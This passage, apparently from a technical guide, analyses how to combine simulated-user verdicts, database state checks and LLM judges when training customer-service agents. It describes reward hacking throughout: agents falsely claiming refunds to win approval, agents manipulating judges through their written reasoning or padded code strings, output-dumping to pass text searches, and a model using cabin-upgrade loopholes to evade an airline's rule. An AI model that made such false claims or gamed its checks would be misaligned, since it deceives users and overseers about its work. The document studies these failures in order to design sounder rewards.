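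Giving the judge access to the database doesn't guarantee that it will use the evidence well. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that could query the environment with the same models reading only the record of the episode. Access raised F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of successes found, by about 13 points on average. But the gains on Postgres database tasks were much smaller. GPT-5-mini went from 65.5 to 67.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 66.3 to 72.7.

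Those scores are worse than they look, because Shi and colleagues kept roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, and a judge that approved everything would score about 67 on such a set. These judges had to search the database for changes themselves. Sparing them that search is a good reason to provide a ready-made state difference, though the study didn't test doing so.

An agent's own account can also sway the judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that manipulating the written reasoning of agents that operate websites, while leaving their actions unchanged, raised judges' false accept rates by 20 to 30 points. The simplest precaution is to remove the agent's private reasoning from the record before the judge reads it. The messages to the customer have to stay, though, and an agent can learn to write those for the judge too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving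 agent for finding defects whose pass rate on one judged measure rose from 23.1% to 80.0% only because it had adapted to the judge's phrasing, while its precision in finding defects stayed the same.

### Limiting the judge to what a program can't check

Gaia2 is a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated phone apps, such as email, calendars and shopping. Its verifier gives the language model a much smaller role. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) starts from a minimal list of actions that a person has recorded as the solution. The list contains only write actions, which are those that change something, and includes messages to the user. The agent can look things up any number of times.

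The verifier first checks that the agent called the same write tools the same number of times as the reference solution. Then it tries to match each reference action to one of the agent's. A *hard check* compares fields that must match exactly, such as the ID of the email that the agent is answering. A *soft check* uses a language model to judge whether flexible text, such as the body of the email, is equivalent to the reference. The verifier also checks that the agent acted in an acceptable order and, where timing matters, on time. If any reference action has no match, the agent fails.

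For the refund, hard checks would cover the item, the $40 and the card. A soft check would cover whether the agent told the customer where the money was going, and the order check could require the explanation to come before the payment. These checks would catch an agent that first put the money on a gift card and then reversed the mistake, which a comparison of final states might miss. But the verifier accepts only one set of write actions. If the reference solution sends a message through one app and the agent uses another, the agent fails, even if the user wouldn't care.

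On 450 hand-labelled episodes, the verifier agreed with the human label 98% of the time, had a precision of 99%, and accepted 95% of the successes. When the same language model judged the whole episode alone, with all the criteria in its prompt, it agreed 72% of the time, had a precision of 53%, and accepted 83% of the successes. These figures imply that about a third of the episodes were successes, and that the judge alone accepted about 33% of the failures, while the verifier accepted less than 1%. The verifier also worked well with two other language models, although it then accepted only 89% of the successes.

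Despite this accuracy on ordinary episodes, an agent in training learned to exploit an early version of the verifier. This happened in search tasks, where the only write action is the final answer to the user. Hard checks have almost nothing to test there, so the result depends on the soft check. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex strings of code. The language model accepted one message that consisted largely of nested template commands for counting calendar events and never named the contact the user had asked about.

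*ARE* (2025), the first report on the platform behind Gaia2, already described this exploit. The remedy was another soft check, the same for every task, on the style of the message. Froger and colleagues write that it stopped the exploit in later experiments, but they don't give figures. They also test the verifier with deliberately altered solutions, and acknowledge that such tests catch only behaviour someone has anticipated.

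### When the judge should overrule the state check

Existing systems differ in how much authority they give a judge. In Agent World Model, the judge makes the final decision. *ParaAgent* uses a program's score instead of the judge's wherever a program can evaluate the task. Meta's *Judge System for Scenario Validation*, the documentation for the Gaia2 verifier, describes a version with the language model switched off. *EnvFactory* (2026), another system for training tool-using agents, argues that final database states alone can't show whether an agent used its tools correctly, but it addresses this with a weighted score for matching a reference sequence of tool calls rather than a judge.

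The risk of letting the judge overrule the state check depends on the direction. Letting it fail an episode that passed the check is fairly safe, because the agent gains nothing by persuading the judge to fail it. The judge will wrongly reject some episodes, but it can also catch an agent that issued the refund without explaining it or without first getting the customer's confirmation.

Letting the judge pass an episode that failed the state check is riskier, because the agent can gain by misleading the judge. It also has the same trade-off as the "either may pass" rule. In the earlier example of 1,000 episodes, half of them successes, the state check rejected 50 successes and 475 failures. Suppose the judge is as accurate as the one that worked alone on Gaia2, and its errors are independent of the state check's. It would then correctly pass about 42 of the rejected successes and wrongly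 pass about 157 of the rejected failures.

If the state check rejected half of all successes, the same judge would recover about 208 of them and accept about 157 failures, so letting it overrule the check would help. Agent World Model may be closer to this situation because its programs are generated and often have bugs. That would explain why its judge was so useful. A developer with well-tested target states shouldn't copy the arrangement without measuring both error rates. The calculation assumes that the judge's false accept rate stays the same during training, and the Gaia2 exploit shows that it may not.

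A judge with this power should therefore have to base its decision on evidence that the agent can't simply write, such as tool results and database records. The developer can require the judge to identify the record that justifies a pass and have a program confirm that the record exists. Under τ²-bench's looser refund policy, for example, the judge could accept $40 on an existing gift card even if the target state listed only the original card, because the payment would appear in the state difference. It could never accept a promised refund when the state difference was empty. If applied to every task, that restriction would also have failed the agent whose routine left the database unchanged, but an occasional false reject is acceptable if it keeps the judge from rewarding refunds that never happened.

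## Reading and using disagreements

The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause, which can't be determined from the two verdicts alone. If the agent promised something and didn't do it, the agent needs correcting, but if the target state contains the wrong card, the task needs repairing. The developer therefore needs to read a sample of the disagreements, or have a judge read them, before deciding how training should handle them.

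### The user approves but the state check fails

The most worrying cause of disagreement is an agent falsely claiming to have made a change, which some models do far more often than others. For example, the agent reports a refund and the simulated customer approves, but the record contains no successful refund call. A program can find many of these episodes by listing those in which the customer approved and the task required a change, but the database did not change.

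An honest mistake can look the same to the customer as a false claim. Suppose the order contains two $40 items and the agent refunds the wrong one. The tool confirms a refund, the agent reports it, and the customer is pleased. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an audit of agents that operate websites and desktop software, attributes 39.3% of genuine failures to poor checking. In most of these, the agent carried on without noticing that an action had no effect. Such an agent could also report a refund in good faith when none had gone through. Reviewers can't observe intentions, so a practical test for a false claim is whether the message contradicts tool results that the agent had already received.

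Sometimes the disagreement arises because the agent reaches a token or step limit. Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately degraded an agent by changing settings such as these limits. Its average benchmark reward fell from 0.66 to 0.05, while customer satisfaction ratings barely changed. The degraded variant with the highest human rating, 4.6 out of 7, stopped in the middle of its task and earned a reward of 0.

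The simulated user can cause the failure too. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, lists errors by the simulated caller that make the final database wrong through no fault of the agent. The caller may ask for a change that isn't in its script, or repeat a request so that the agent carries it out twice. It may also give the agent necessary information and hang up in the same turn, before the agent can act. A judge model reads the conversation and the agent's tool calls to catch these errors.

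The remaining causes lie in the state check. Anthropic describes an overly strict comparison in CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce published research results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% at first, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…. After a researcher fixed the errors and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. The research organisation METR found that the instructions for some of its tasks were to reach a certain score, but the grader required agents to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions failed.

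Wrong fails like these aren't rare, but their frequency depends heavily on the check. The audit of computer-use agents found that 15.3% of the failing verdicts it examined across five benchmarks were wrong, 10.7% because the grader rejected acceptable work and 4.7% because the task was broken. Programs that inspect the final state produced 10 wrong verdicts out of 57 on OSWorld and none out of 24 on WorkArena.

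A target state can also be correct but omit another valid solution. *One Success Isn't Reliability* avoids this by keeping only tasks with a single correct final state. That makes failures easier to interpret, but an agent trained on such tasks gets no practice at choosing between acceptable solutions.

GRPO makes the diagnosis easier because it produces several attempts at each task. If six of eight attempts put the $40 on the same existing gift card and the customer approves each time, the reviewer should check the target state before blaming the agent. Anthropic says that when a frontier model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is usually broken. Repeated failure is weaker evidence with a small model early in training, because the task may be too hard for it.

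| Cause | What the reviewer typically finds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | The agent reports a change that its tool results contradict or don't support | Withhold the reward or penalize the claim |
| Honest mistake | The agent changed the wrong record, or missed a failed call | Withhold the reward |
| Error by the simulated user | The customer left its script, repeated a request or ended too early | Discard the episode and repair the simulator |
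| Wrong target state | The target contradicts the policy or the customer's instructions | Correct the target |
| Valid alternative | The final state differs from the target, but the policy allows it | Add it to the accepted states |

### The user objects but the state check passes

Many of these disagreements come from correct refusals, which leave the customer unhappy and the database rightly unchanged. The developer can list in advance the tasks that call for a refusal, but a reviewer still has to check that the agent refused and gave the right reason.

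In other episodes, the agent did the work but reported it badly, as when it refunded the $40 and wrote only that the case was closed. State checks usually miss this. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the verdict on 477 of the 507 tasks depends only on the final state and side effects, so an agent can make the right change, misreport it to the user and still pass. This weakness is a tradeoff for keeping a judge's inconsistency out of the score.

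People also mark down a system that reaches the right result in a confusing way. Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues (2011), in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, tested a telephone system that helped callers find restaurants and pubs in Cambridge. Paid callers received tasks such as getting the address, phone number and postcode of a pub that allows children and has a television. At the end of the call, they pressed 1 if they believed they had succeeded and 0 if not. The researchers also calculated whether the system had provided everything in the task. Among calls that had completed the task, callers approved 80% when the system chose its actions at random and 94% when it was trained. The random system completed only about 20 calls, so the difference is uncertain, but it fits the idea that a user verdict can reflect poor service that a check of the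 result misses.

A simulated user may also object for no good reason. For example, it might keep insisting on a gift card even though its script says to accept the original card once the agent explains the policy. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), which tests agents that search medical records, breaks down the errors that made simulation reruns necessary. In 41.8% of cases the simulated user left out details it was supposed to give, in 19.5% it ended the conversation too early, and in 15.6% it did something its instructions didn't mention. Having the model correct one error sometimes introduced another.

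Those percentages describe the mix of errors, not how common errors are. *AppWorld-UL* reports a manual review in which only 4 of 312 simulated-user responses (1.3%) were judged wrong. Even at that rate, if errors were independent, a conversation with ten such responses would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one wrong response.

The agent's pass rate won't reveal a poor simulated user. In Jain and Sandhu's tests on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the same agent passed 94.7% of the time with either of two models as the customer. Yet one model scored 0.474 for how well it played its role, and the other scored 0.737. A more direct way to find such faults is to read episodes in which the user's objection makes no sense.

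### How likely an exploit is

An agent's false claim is an exploit if it wins the simulated user's approval and the reward gives any credit for that approval. The probability that a given disagreement comes from an exploit depends on how often the agent makes false claims and how often other causes produce the same verdicts.

Suppose that out of 1,000 episodes, 600 succeed, 50 contain false claims, and 350 fail honestly. The state check wrongly fails 10% of the successes and fails all the other episodes. The simulated user approves 95% of the successes that the check failed, 80% of the episodes with false claims, and 20% of the honest failures. Later in training, 200 episodes contain false claims and 200 fail honestly, while every other rate stays the same.

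| What happened | Episodes, early | u = 1, s = 0, early | Episodes, later | u = 1, s = 0, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 600 | 57 | 600 | 57 |
| False claim | 50 | 40 | 200 | 160 |
| Honest failure | 350 | 70 | 200 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 167 | 1,000 | 257 |

Early in training, there are 167 disagreements in which the customer approves but the state check fails, and 40 of them (24%) are false claims. Later, 160 of 257 are false claims (62%). A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence of an exploit, and the rise in their number from 167 to 257 is stronger evidence.

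Even a rise in disagreements has other possible explanations. Suppose the agent still makes only 50 false claims, with 350 honest failures, but has become better at finding solutions that the task writers didn't anticipate. If the state check now wrongly fails 25% of the 600 successes, there are about 250 disagreements, nearly as many as with 200 false claims, but only 16% of them are false claims. Reading 20 disagreements would usually show which explanation is right, since about 12 would contain false claims if the agent were making 200 of them, and about 3 if it were finding unanticipated solutions. At the earlier review's pace of 10.8 minutes per episode, that would take less than four hours.

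The Cambridge telephone experiment shows that approval of failures can rise without any exploit. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

| System | Tasks fully completed | Approval of uncompleted tasks | Approved but uncompleted, share of all calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 17.7% | 26% | 21% |
| Learning from callers' ratings | 53.8% | 57% | 26% |
| Trained on a simulated user | 63.7% | 68% | 25% |

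Callers approved of failures most often with the system that had trained on a simulated user, so it can't have learned to win that approval from their ratings. Gašić and colleagues suggest that callers easily notice failure when a system behaves irrationally, but find a system that behaves sensibly harder to judge and lean towards rating the call a success. The approval rate for failures more than doubled while the share of calls with this disagreement changed by only about five points, so a developer should track both figures.

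The normal level of disagreement also varies by domain. Bodhwani and colleagues had a language model rate conversations as a customer would, without seeing the tool calls or the task. Among the conversations it rated as satisfying, the agent had failed the task in 62.1% of the airline conversations and 24.1% of the retail ones. If a training run shifts towards airline tasks, disagreements could rise with no change in the agent, so each domain needs its own baseline.

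In the same study, satisfaction was almost unrelated to success. Three people rated 150 τ²-bench conversations, and 57.5% of those they found satisfying had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. A language model that saw the tool calls and the customer's goal instead rated how well the agent had resolved the task and followed policy. Only 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40.2% overall. The study treats the benchmark's reward as correct, so some of the failures may be valid solutions that the benchmark rejected. The human ratings also measured satisfaction, not whether the customer thought the task was done.

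### The basic economy ticket

In one of τ²-bench's airline tasks, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later. The airline's policy forbids changing flights on these tickets, so the correct response in the benchmark is to refuse.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, found a way around the rule against changing basic economy flights. In the part of its reasoning printed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model noted that the policy lets any passenger change cabin, even from basic economy, and lets passengers in other cabins change their flights. It therefore proposed upgrading the customer to economy or business and then changing the flights. This would cost the customer more, but the model called it "a legitimate path within the policy". The benchmark scored the attempt as a failure.

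Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model shows that it found loopholes like this in other episodes too. Sometimes it moved the customer back to a cheaper cabin after changing the flights. In other episodes, it cancelled the ticket and made a new booking, arguing that this didn't count as a modification. The behaviour appeared without any instruction to look for loopholes and persisted across several versions of the model during testing. The model seemed to be motivated by empathy. Its reasoning included "This is heartbreaking" when a customer needed to rebook after a death in the family.

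A simulated customer who got the flights it wanted would presumably approve if asked. A program would then record u = 1, s = 0, just as it does for an empty promise, even though here the agent told the truth and the booking changed.

On one reading, the agent gave better service than the task's author had thought possible. Anthropic calls the solution insightful and legitimate in its launch announcement. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, unless someone has told the agent to follow the spirit of the rules or to maximize short-term profit. He argues that a good human representative would do the same, and reports that some have done so for him in exactly this situation. The airline can change the rule if it objects.

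The other reading is that the agent evaded the purpose of the policy. Anthropic writes in the system card that the upgrade led to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent", and describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. Anthropic also acknowledges in the launch announcement that clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. When Mowshowitz put the case to several models, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 all sided with the airline, while Opus 4.5 leaned towards helping the customer but called it a hard decision.

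Both readings are reasonable, and the loopholes call for different answers. A customer who upgrades and stays in the better cabin has arguably paid for a flexible ticket. Upgrading only to change the flights and then downgrading is harder to defend, because the customer ends up with the cheap ticket and the flexibility that the airline sells separately. The policy's owner has to decide what the airline meant by its rule, because comparing databases can't settle that.

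Once the owner has decided whether to allow the upgrade, the developer can easily make the reward and the policy agree. To forbid it, the developer can state explicitly in the policy that the intent is to prevent any route to a modification. Anthropic found that the model stopped using the loopholes when the policy included this statement. To allow the upgrade, the developer can add the resulting booking to the accepted final states.

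Leaving such tasks unrepaired can distort comparisons between agents. Anthropic also tested its models on a corrected version of the airline tasks, which fixed the loopholes and other faults in the setup and grading. Opus 4.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same on the original tasks (70.1% and 70%), but 87.8% and 77.4% on the corrected ones. These gains reflect all the corrections together, so they don't show how often either model used a loophole.

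An unrepaired task produces a misleading score, and in training it can also teach the agent bad habits. Withholding the reward from all solutions of this kind might teach the agent to stop looking for legitimate ways to help, while rewarding them all would teach it to search policies for gaps. Suppose the refund policy requires the $40 to go to the original card but also allows customers to exchange an item for a gift card. An agent that searches for gaps could relabel any refund as an exchange, which the developer might not want even if the wording permits it.

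### Withholding the reward or adding a penalty

When the customer approves but the state check fails, the simplest response is to give no reward, as "both must pass" and the gate already do. This is a good default because it denies credit for both false claims and honest mistakes, without anyone having to tell them apart. But it also denies reward to successful attempts that the check wrongly failed, which made up 57 of the 167 disagreements early in the example above.

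A penalty goes further by making a false promise worse than doing nothing. Suppose a developer keeps the gate but gives a reward of −0.5 when u = 1 and s = 0. For the group with the four different endings of the refund, GRPO then gives these advantages:

| Rule | u = 1, s = 1 | u = 1, s = 0 | u = 0, s = 1 | u = 0, s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1.31 | −0.97 | 0.63 | −0.97 |
| Gate with penalty | 1.19 | −1.36 | 0.68 | −0.51 |

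This penalty causes a problem when every attempt at a task fails. If the customer approves two of four failed attempts, the rewards are −0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The size of the penalty cancels out, as the weight on the user verdict did earlier. The agent now learns to avoid approval whenever it can't complete a task. Training would favour an attempt that annoyed the customer over one in which the agent apologized, explained that the refund system was down, arranged a call back and won the customer's approval for its honesty.

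Penalising the disagreement would also punish valid solutions, most heavily when they please the customer most. The agent that upgraded the basic economy ticket would score lower than one that ignored the customer. It is safer to penalise the false claim, using a program or a judge to confirm that the agent's message reports a change that its tool results contradict. The honest apology then earns zero and the false claim earns −0.5, so training favours honesty even when no attempt succeeds.

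When the user objects and the state check passes, a penalty makes little sense, because many of those episodes are correct refusals.

### Discarding disagreements

Before language models could simulate the customer, researchers at Cambridge excluded conversations from training when the user and an objective check disagreed.

The idea of discarding conversations where the two signals disagree came from the telephone experiment. Gašić and colleagues took 1,952 recorded conversations and found that the caller's rating matched the objective check in 1,362 of them. They trained one version of the system on all the conversations and another on only the matching ones. The second version performed better when both were tested on a simulated user. This is fairly direct evidence that discarding can help, though the test included no new human callers.

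Gašić, Breslin and colleagues (2013), in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, then applied the filter during live training. Paid callers again received restaurant-finding tasks and rated their own success. A program checked the information the system gave against the assigned task, and the system learned from a conversation only if the program's verdict matched the caller's. Of the first 1,274 conversations, 1,081 passed the filter.

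The performance curve was smooth, without the fluctuations of the earlier experiment. After 1,000 training conversations with people, the system succeeded in 96.8% of 410 test calls, compared with 93.5% for a version trained on 10,000 simulated conversations. This shows that training with the filter can work well, but not how much the filter contributed, because no version learned from people without it, and the researchers had also changed the dialogue system and improved the learning method since 2011. The group still used the filter in *Dialogue manager domain adaptation using Gaussian process reinforcement learning* (Gašić, Mrkšić and colleagues, 2016), which trained systems on several subjects at once.

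*On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) compared restaurant-finding systems that differed only in how they calculated the reward. One learned from every conversation, using the user's rating. Another learned only from conversations on which the rating and the objective check agreed, and needed about 700 conversations to collect 500 it could use. Towards the end of those 500, users rated 85.0% of conversations with the filtered system as successful, against 90.7% with the system that used ratings alone.

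This result may not contradict the 2011 one, because the outcome measure was the user's own rating. The system trained on ratings was learning exactly what the experiment measured. The filter removed conversations that users had approved but that failed the objective check, so the system trained with it had less practice at winning approval. That system's users may still have received as much of the information they needed, or more. The difference of 5.7 points is also only about twice its standard error, with three training runs for each system.

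The users were paid to carry out assigned tasks, which affects what a disagreement means. In one of the paper's examples, the user must find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The user finds the restaurant and gets the phone number but forgets to ask for the address, then reports success, while the objective check records a failure. Someone who really wanted dinner would probably have noticed the missing address or not needed it. Su and colleagues report that users often forgot parts of their tasks and sometimes gave careless ratings. Discarding the dialogues where the two disagree is a natural response to this noise, since the system did not cause it.

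The case for discarding disagreements is weaker when the agent causes them by making false claims. Suppose that in four attempts at a refund, the agent succeeds once, honestly reports failure once, and falsely claims success twice. Discarding the two false claims leaves a success and an honest failure, with advantages of +1 and −1. Training then discourages the agent from admitting failure but not from falsely claiming success. With the gate, all three failures get the same advantage of −0.58. Discarding can therefore make false claims relatively more common even though it never rewards them.

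Discarding disagreements also fails to remove the errors that both signals share. In the invented sample of 1,000 labelled episodes used to measure error rates, the signals disagreed on 230. Of the 770 episodes left after discarding those, 90 (11.7%) have the wrong verdict, while the state check alone was wrong in 14% of all 1,000. But all 90 are failures that both signals accepted, and the discarded episodes include 120 failures that the state check had correctly rejected. The gap between the acceptance rates for successes and failures is 0.654 after discarding, slightly worse than the state check's 0.675.

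The filter also changes which tasks the agent learns from. It tends to remove tasks with a wrong target state, which is useful. It may also remove tasks that call for a refusal, if the simulated user keeps objecting to correct refusals, and the agent then gets less practice at refusing.

It is better to discard an episode for a known fault than for the disagreement itself. If a separate check finds that the simulated user hung up early or made a request outside its script, the episode is poor evidence about the agent, whatever the values of u and s. *EVA-Bench* uses its list of caller errors this way. Because the check looks for faults in the simulated user, an agent can't avoid a penalty by making a false promise convincing.

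### Asking a person about some of them

Human reviewers can tell the causes apart, but they can't review every disagreement during training. Reviewing the 230 disagreements in the invented sample would take about 41 hours, and a single training step can involve a thousand episodes.

Su and colleagues asked users for feedback less often by training a statistical model to predict the user's rating from the conversation, along with how certain the prediction was. If the prediction was uncertain, the system asked the user whether the conversation had succeeded. Otherwise it used the prediction as the reward. They also designed the model to allow for wrong ratings, so a single careless answer had less influence.

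This system asked for only about 150 ratings in 850 conversations. The outcome was again the user's rating. Towards the end of the first 500 conversations, the system scored about as highly as the one that asked every time (91.7% against 90.7%). Over the remaining 350, it scored significantly higher (90.9% against 87.1%).

The model's confidence was a poor guide to failures, though. In the 2,096 conversations for which it didn't ask, users reported 204 failures, and the model predicted only 52% of them. For the refund agent, a similar scheme could miss a polished false promise because it resembles a successful conversation. Some episodes for review should therefore come from a random sample.

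Sorting disagreements by task saves time. If a task's target state is wrong, one reviewer can read two or three attempts and settle every disagreement the error caused. Reviewers should start with tasks where many attempts end in the same unexpected state and tasks that suddenly stopped passing. A program can identify most cases where the agent announced a refund but the database didn't change, so reviewers don't need to spend long on those.

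The reviewer's verdict usually arrives too late for the training step that produced the episode, so it is mainly useful for repairing the task before the agent sees it again. Vaghasiya and colleagues store expert verdicts separately from the benchmark's official ones, which lets a developer correct a target state, recompute s for the saved attempts and check the result against the reviewer's labels. Until someone has done that, it is safest to leave a suspect task out of training, because each further attempt may teach the agent to avoid a solution that works.

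## Rewarding tasks that leave no trace in the database

The gate stops the agent from earning reward for a false promise only when the task requires a database change. If the correct outcome is an unchanged database, an agent that changes nothing passes the state check, regardless of what it told the customer.

Suppose the company gives refunds only within 30 days of delivery. The $40 item arrived 45 days ago, but the customer thinks it arrived about three weeks ago. The agent should look up the delivery date, refuse the refund and explain why. The target state is now the same as the starting state, so all four attempts in this table pass the state check. The simulated user approves only the attempt that promises money.

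| What the agent does | u | s | Gate, s(0.7 + 0.3u) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order, refuses and explains why | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.58 |
| Never replies | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.58 |
| Refuses without opening the order | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.58 |
| Falsely says that $40 is on its way | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.73 |

The "both must pass" gate gives the lie the highest reward, and GRPO reinforces it as strongly as it would a single real success. A weighted sum produces the same advantages, because s is always 1 and only u varies. Even if the simulated user also approves the honest refusal, the refusal and the lie get the same reward. The developer therefore needs other evidence in place of s.

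### Finding the affected tasks

Four common kinds of task have this problem:

| Task | What the agent has to get right | What else leaves the same database |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question, such as when the return period ends | The answer | A wrong answer |
| Refusing a request | The decision and the reason | Silence, a lucky guess or a false promise |
| Handing over to a person | The decision to hand over, and the choice of team | Giving up on a case the agent could have solved |
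| Giving advice, such as whether to return or exchange | The facts, and a suggestion that suits the customer | Confident bad advice |

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, has two types of tasks. Operational tasks require a change to the environment, while informational tasks require only a report or an analysis in the reply. An agent passes an operational task only if a program and a language-model judge both find that it acted or held back as it should have. For informational tasks, the judge alone decides whether the agent passes.

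A developer can find the tasks that leave no trace in an existing task set by running an agent that does nothing. Any task this agent passes needs evidence beyond the database check, and it passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) replays the reference solution for each of its 555 business tasks, but this won't find them because it shows only that the required state can be reached.

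The answer can also depend on the benchmark version. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) describes a change in how τ²-bench scores its 114 retail tasks. Version 0.2.0 multiplied the database check by a text search for required information. Version 1.0.0, released in March 2026, replaced the text search on 112 tasks with assertions scored by a language model, but only 40 of those tasks list any assertions. The score on the other 74 tasks effectively depends on the database check alone. This change probably explains some of the conflicting descriptions of the benchmark's score.

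Nobody seems to have compared the possible substitutes for s in training, so the order below is based on judgment about how much of the task an agent could skip and still earn the reward.

### Making a refusal leave a record

The best substitute is to change the task so that the state check works again. The developer can give the agent a tool for closing tickets that requires a status and a reason code. The target state for the late refund then contains one new record, with the status "refused" and the reason "return period expired". An agent that does nothing now fails, and one that promises the refund can pass only by filing a record that contradicts its message.

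Handovers can work the same way, with the agent recording which team received the case and why. When the agent gives advice, it can record the option it recommended, provided the task's author can list the acceptable ones. Recording answers to questions helps less, because the record only duplicates the reply.

A reason code is stronger evidence than a ticket status of "resolved" because it has to match a fact that the agent doesn't control. But the agent can still guess. If 60% of the refusals in training involve late returns, an agent that always files the late-return code is right on 60% of them without opening an order. Guessing succeeds less often if the training tasks include several refusal reasons in similar numbers.

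The record also doesn't show what the agent told the customer. An agent could file the correct code and still promise the $40, so the reward needs at least one check on the message.

### Checking what the agent looked up

The agent that refused without opening the order made the right decision by luck. A program can detect this from the tool log, which lists every call the agent made. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around this kind of check, with 663 tasks in banking, healthcare and three other domains. The agent must verify certain conditions before each important action. For example, before scheduling a driving test, it must confirm that the person is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test.

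A program with access to the true answers records a violation if the agent acts when a condition isn't met. It also compares the final database with the correct one and checks the agent's calls against a graph linking each action to the lookups it depends on. The agent has to pass all three tests. The graph is needed because an agent can guess correctly whether to act without doing the lookups. Across the models tested, skipping or misordering required steps was the most common error, followed by wrong decisions about whether an action was allowed. Database mismatches came third, partly because some actions don't change the database.

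Requiring an exact series of calls would reject some valid runs. Anthropic warns that agents regularly find valid approaches that test designers didn't expect, and recommends grading the result rather than the steps. When the agent refuses a request, though, the steps it took provide much of the evidence. A reasonable compromise is to require the agent to obtain certain facts, using any tool that returns them. For the late refund, the only essential fact is the delivery date.

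An agent can game this check by calling every lookup tool in every conversation. Lookups therefore shouldn't earn a reward of their own. Instead, a refusal should earn nothing unless the agent saw the delivery date before replying. The agent could still look up the date and ignore it, so the reason code comes first.

### Checking the facts in the reply

When a customer asks a question, a program has to look for the answer in the agent's message, as τ-bench does with its text search. For the late refund, a similar search could require the message to include the delivery date and the last day for returns.

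An agent can pass a search for required strings by outputting more than the task calls for. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, an agent that output all the data passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, slightly more than an agent that did nothing. Some required strings are also very short, such as "4", so a reply could contain them by chance.

Requiring a fact that the agent has to work out is safer than requiring one it can copy. The order record contains the delivery date but not how many days the customer missed the deadline by, so copying the record into the reply wouldn't produce "15 days". A limit on the reply's length stops the agent from listing every possible number.

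A text search still rejects some correct replies and accepts some wrong ones. It rejects "3 March" when the task's author wrote "March 3", and it accepts a reply that gives the right dates and then promises the refund anyway. Detecting that contradiction requires a judge that understands the message.

### Giving a judge the true answer

Judging is much easier if the developer gives the judge the correct outcome. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for impossible tasks. Conditions in the benchmark change while the agent is working. For example, a clinic may shorten its opening hours after the agent has dispatched a delivery. In 30 of the 227 tasks, the change leaves no permitted way to finish.

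The judge doesn't have to work out that the task is impossible, because its instructions include that fact. It decides only whether the agent recognized this and whether the agent told the user. The reward is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. For the late refund, an agent that stayed silent or made the false promise would get 0. An agent that refused based on a guess would probably get 1, because the judge doesn't check what the agent looked up.

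Hui and colleagues also trained a model with 4 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate 2,212 edited examples of good behaviour, and then trained by reinforcement learning. The judge's verdict was the reward on impossible tasks, and the share of program checks passed was the reward on the others. These are its pass rates, in percent:

| Tasks | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
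|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18.3 | 26.8 | 29.1 |
| Medium | 9.5 | 17.4 | 19.9 |
| Hard | 2.8 | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| Impossible | 10.0 | 61.1 | 64.4 |

The trained model did better than Claude Opus 4.6 on impossible tasks, where Opus passed 52.2%, but worse on hard ones, where Opus passed 23.7%. Nearly all of the improvement on impossible tasks came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added only 3.3 points, or one task out of 30, which is weak evidence that the judge works as a training reward. The uneven results are also a warning, because an agent that gives up more readily would gain a lot on impossible tasks and lose little on hard ones, most of which it would have failed anyway.

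Requests for advice and open questions often have several good answers, so the judge needs a list of criteria, called a *rubric*. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) have language models write a rubric for each prompt before training starts. They also generate small programs that check explicit requirements, such as length, format or a required phrase. Every attempt at a prompt is therefore scored on the same criteria.

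To score a reply, a language model marks each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0). It also gives the whole reply a separate score from 0 to 10. Let r be the weighted average of the rubric marks, c the share of programs that the reply passes, and g the overall score divided by 10. The reward is

(r + c + αg) / (2 + α)

or (r + αg) / (1 + α) if the prompt has no requirements that a program can check. The weight α was 1 when they tested how well the reward ranked existing replies, and it declined gradually during training.

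To measure what each part of the reward contributed, Weng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model several times, changing only the reward. Before training, the model averaged 40.3 on three tests of writing and instruction following. Training raised the average to 47.2 when the reward used the rubric alone, 47.8 when it also included the overall score, and 49.9 when it included the programs as well. Adding the programs helped most on IFEval, where the score rose from 65.7 to 69.2. IFEval tests explicit instructions of the kind the programs check.

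A refund agent needs a different formula. Suppose a polite, thorough refusal gives the wrong delivery date, and a program detects the error but the language model misses it. With c = 0, r = 1, g = 0.9 and α = 1, the reward is still 1.9/3, or 0.63. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't resolve severe disagreements between its parts. A gate such as c(0.7 + 0.3r) would reduce the reward to zero. It would also make better use of what a customer-service developer knows. The programs in the experiment checked only surface features, but this developer has the order records and the policy, and can check the facts.

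### How agents exploit a rubric

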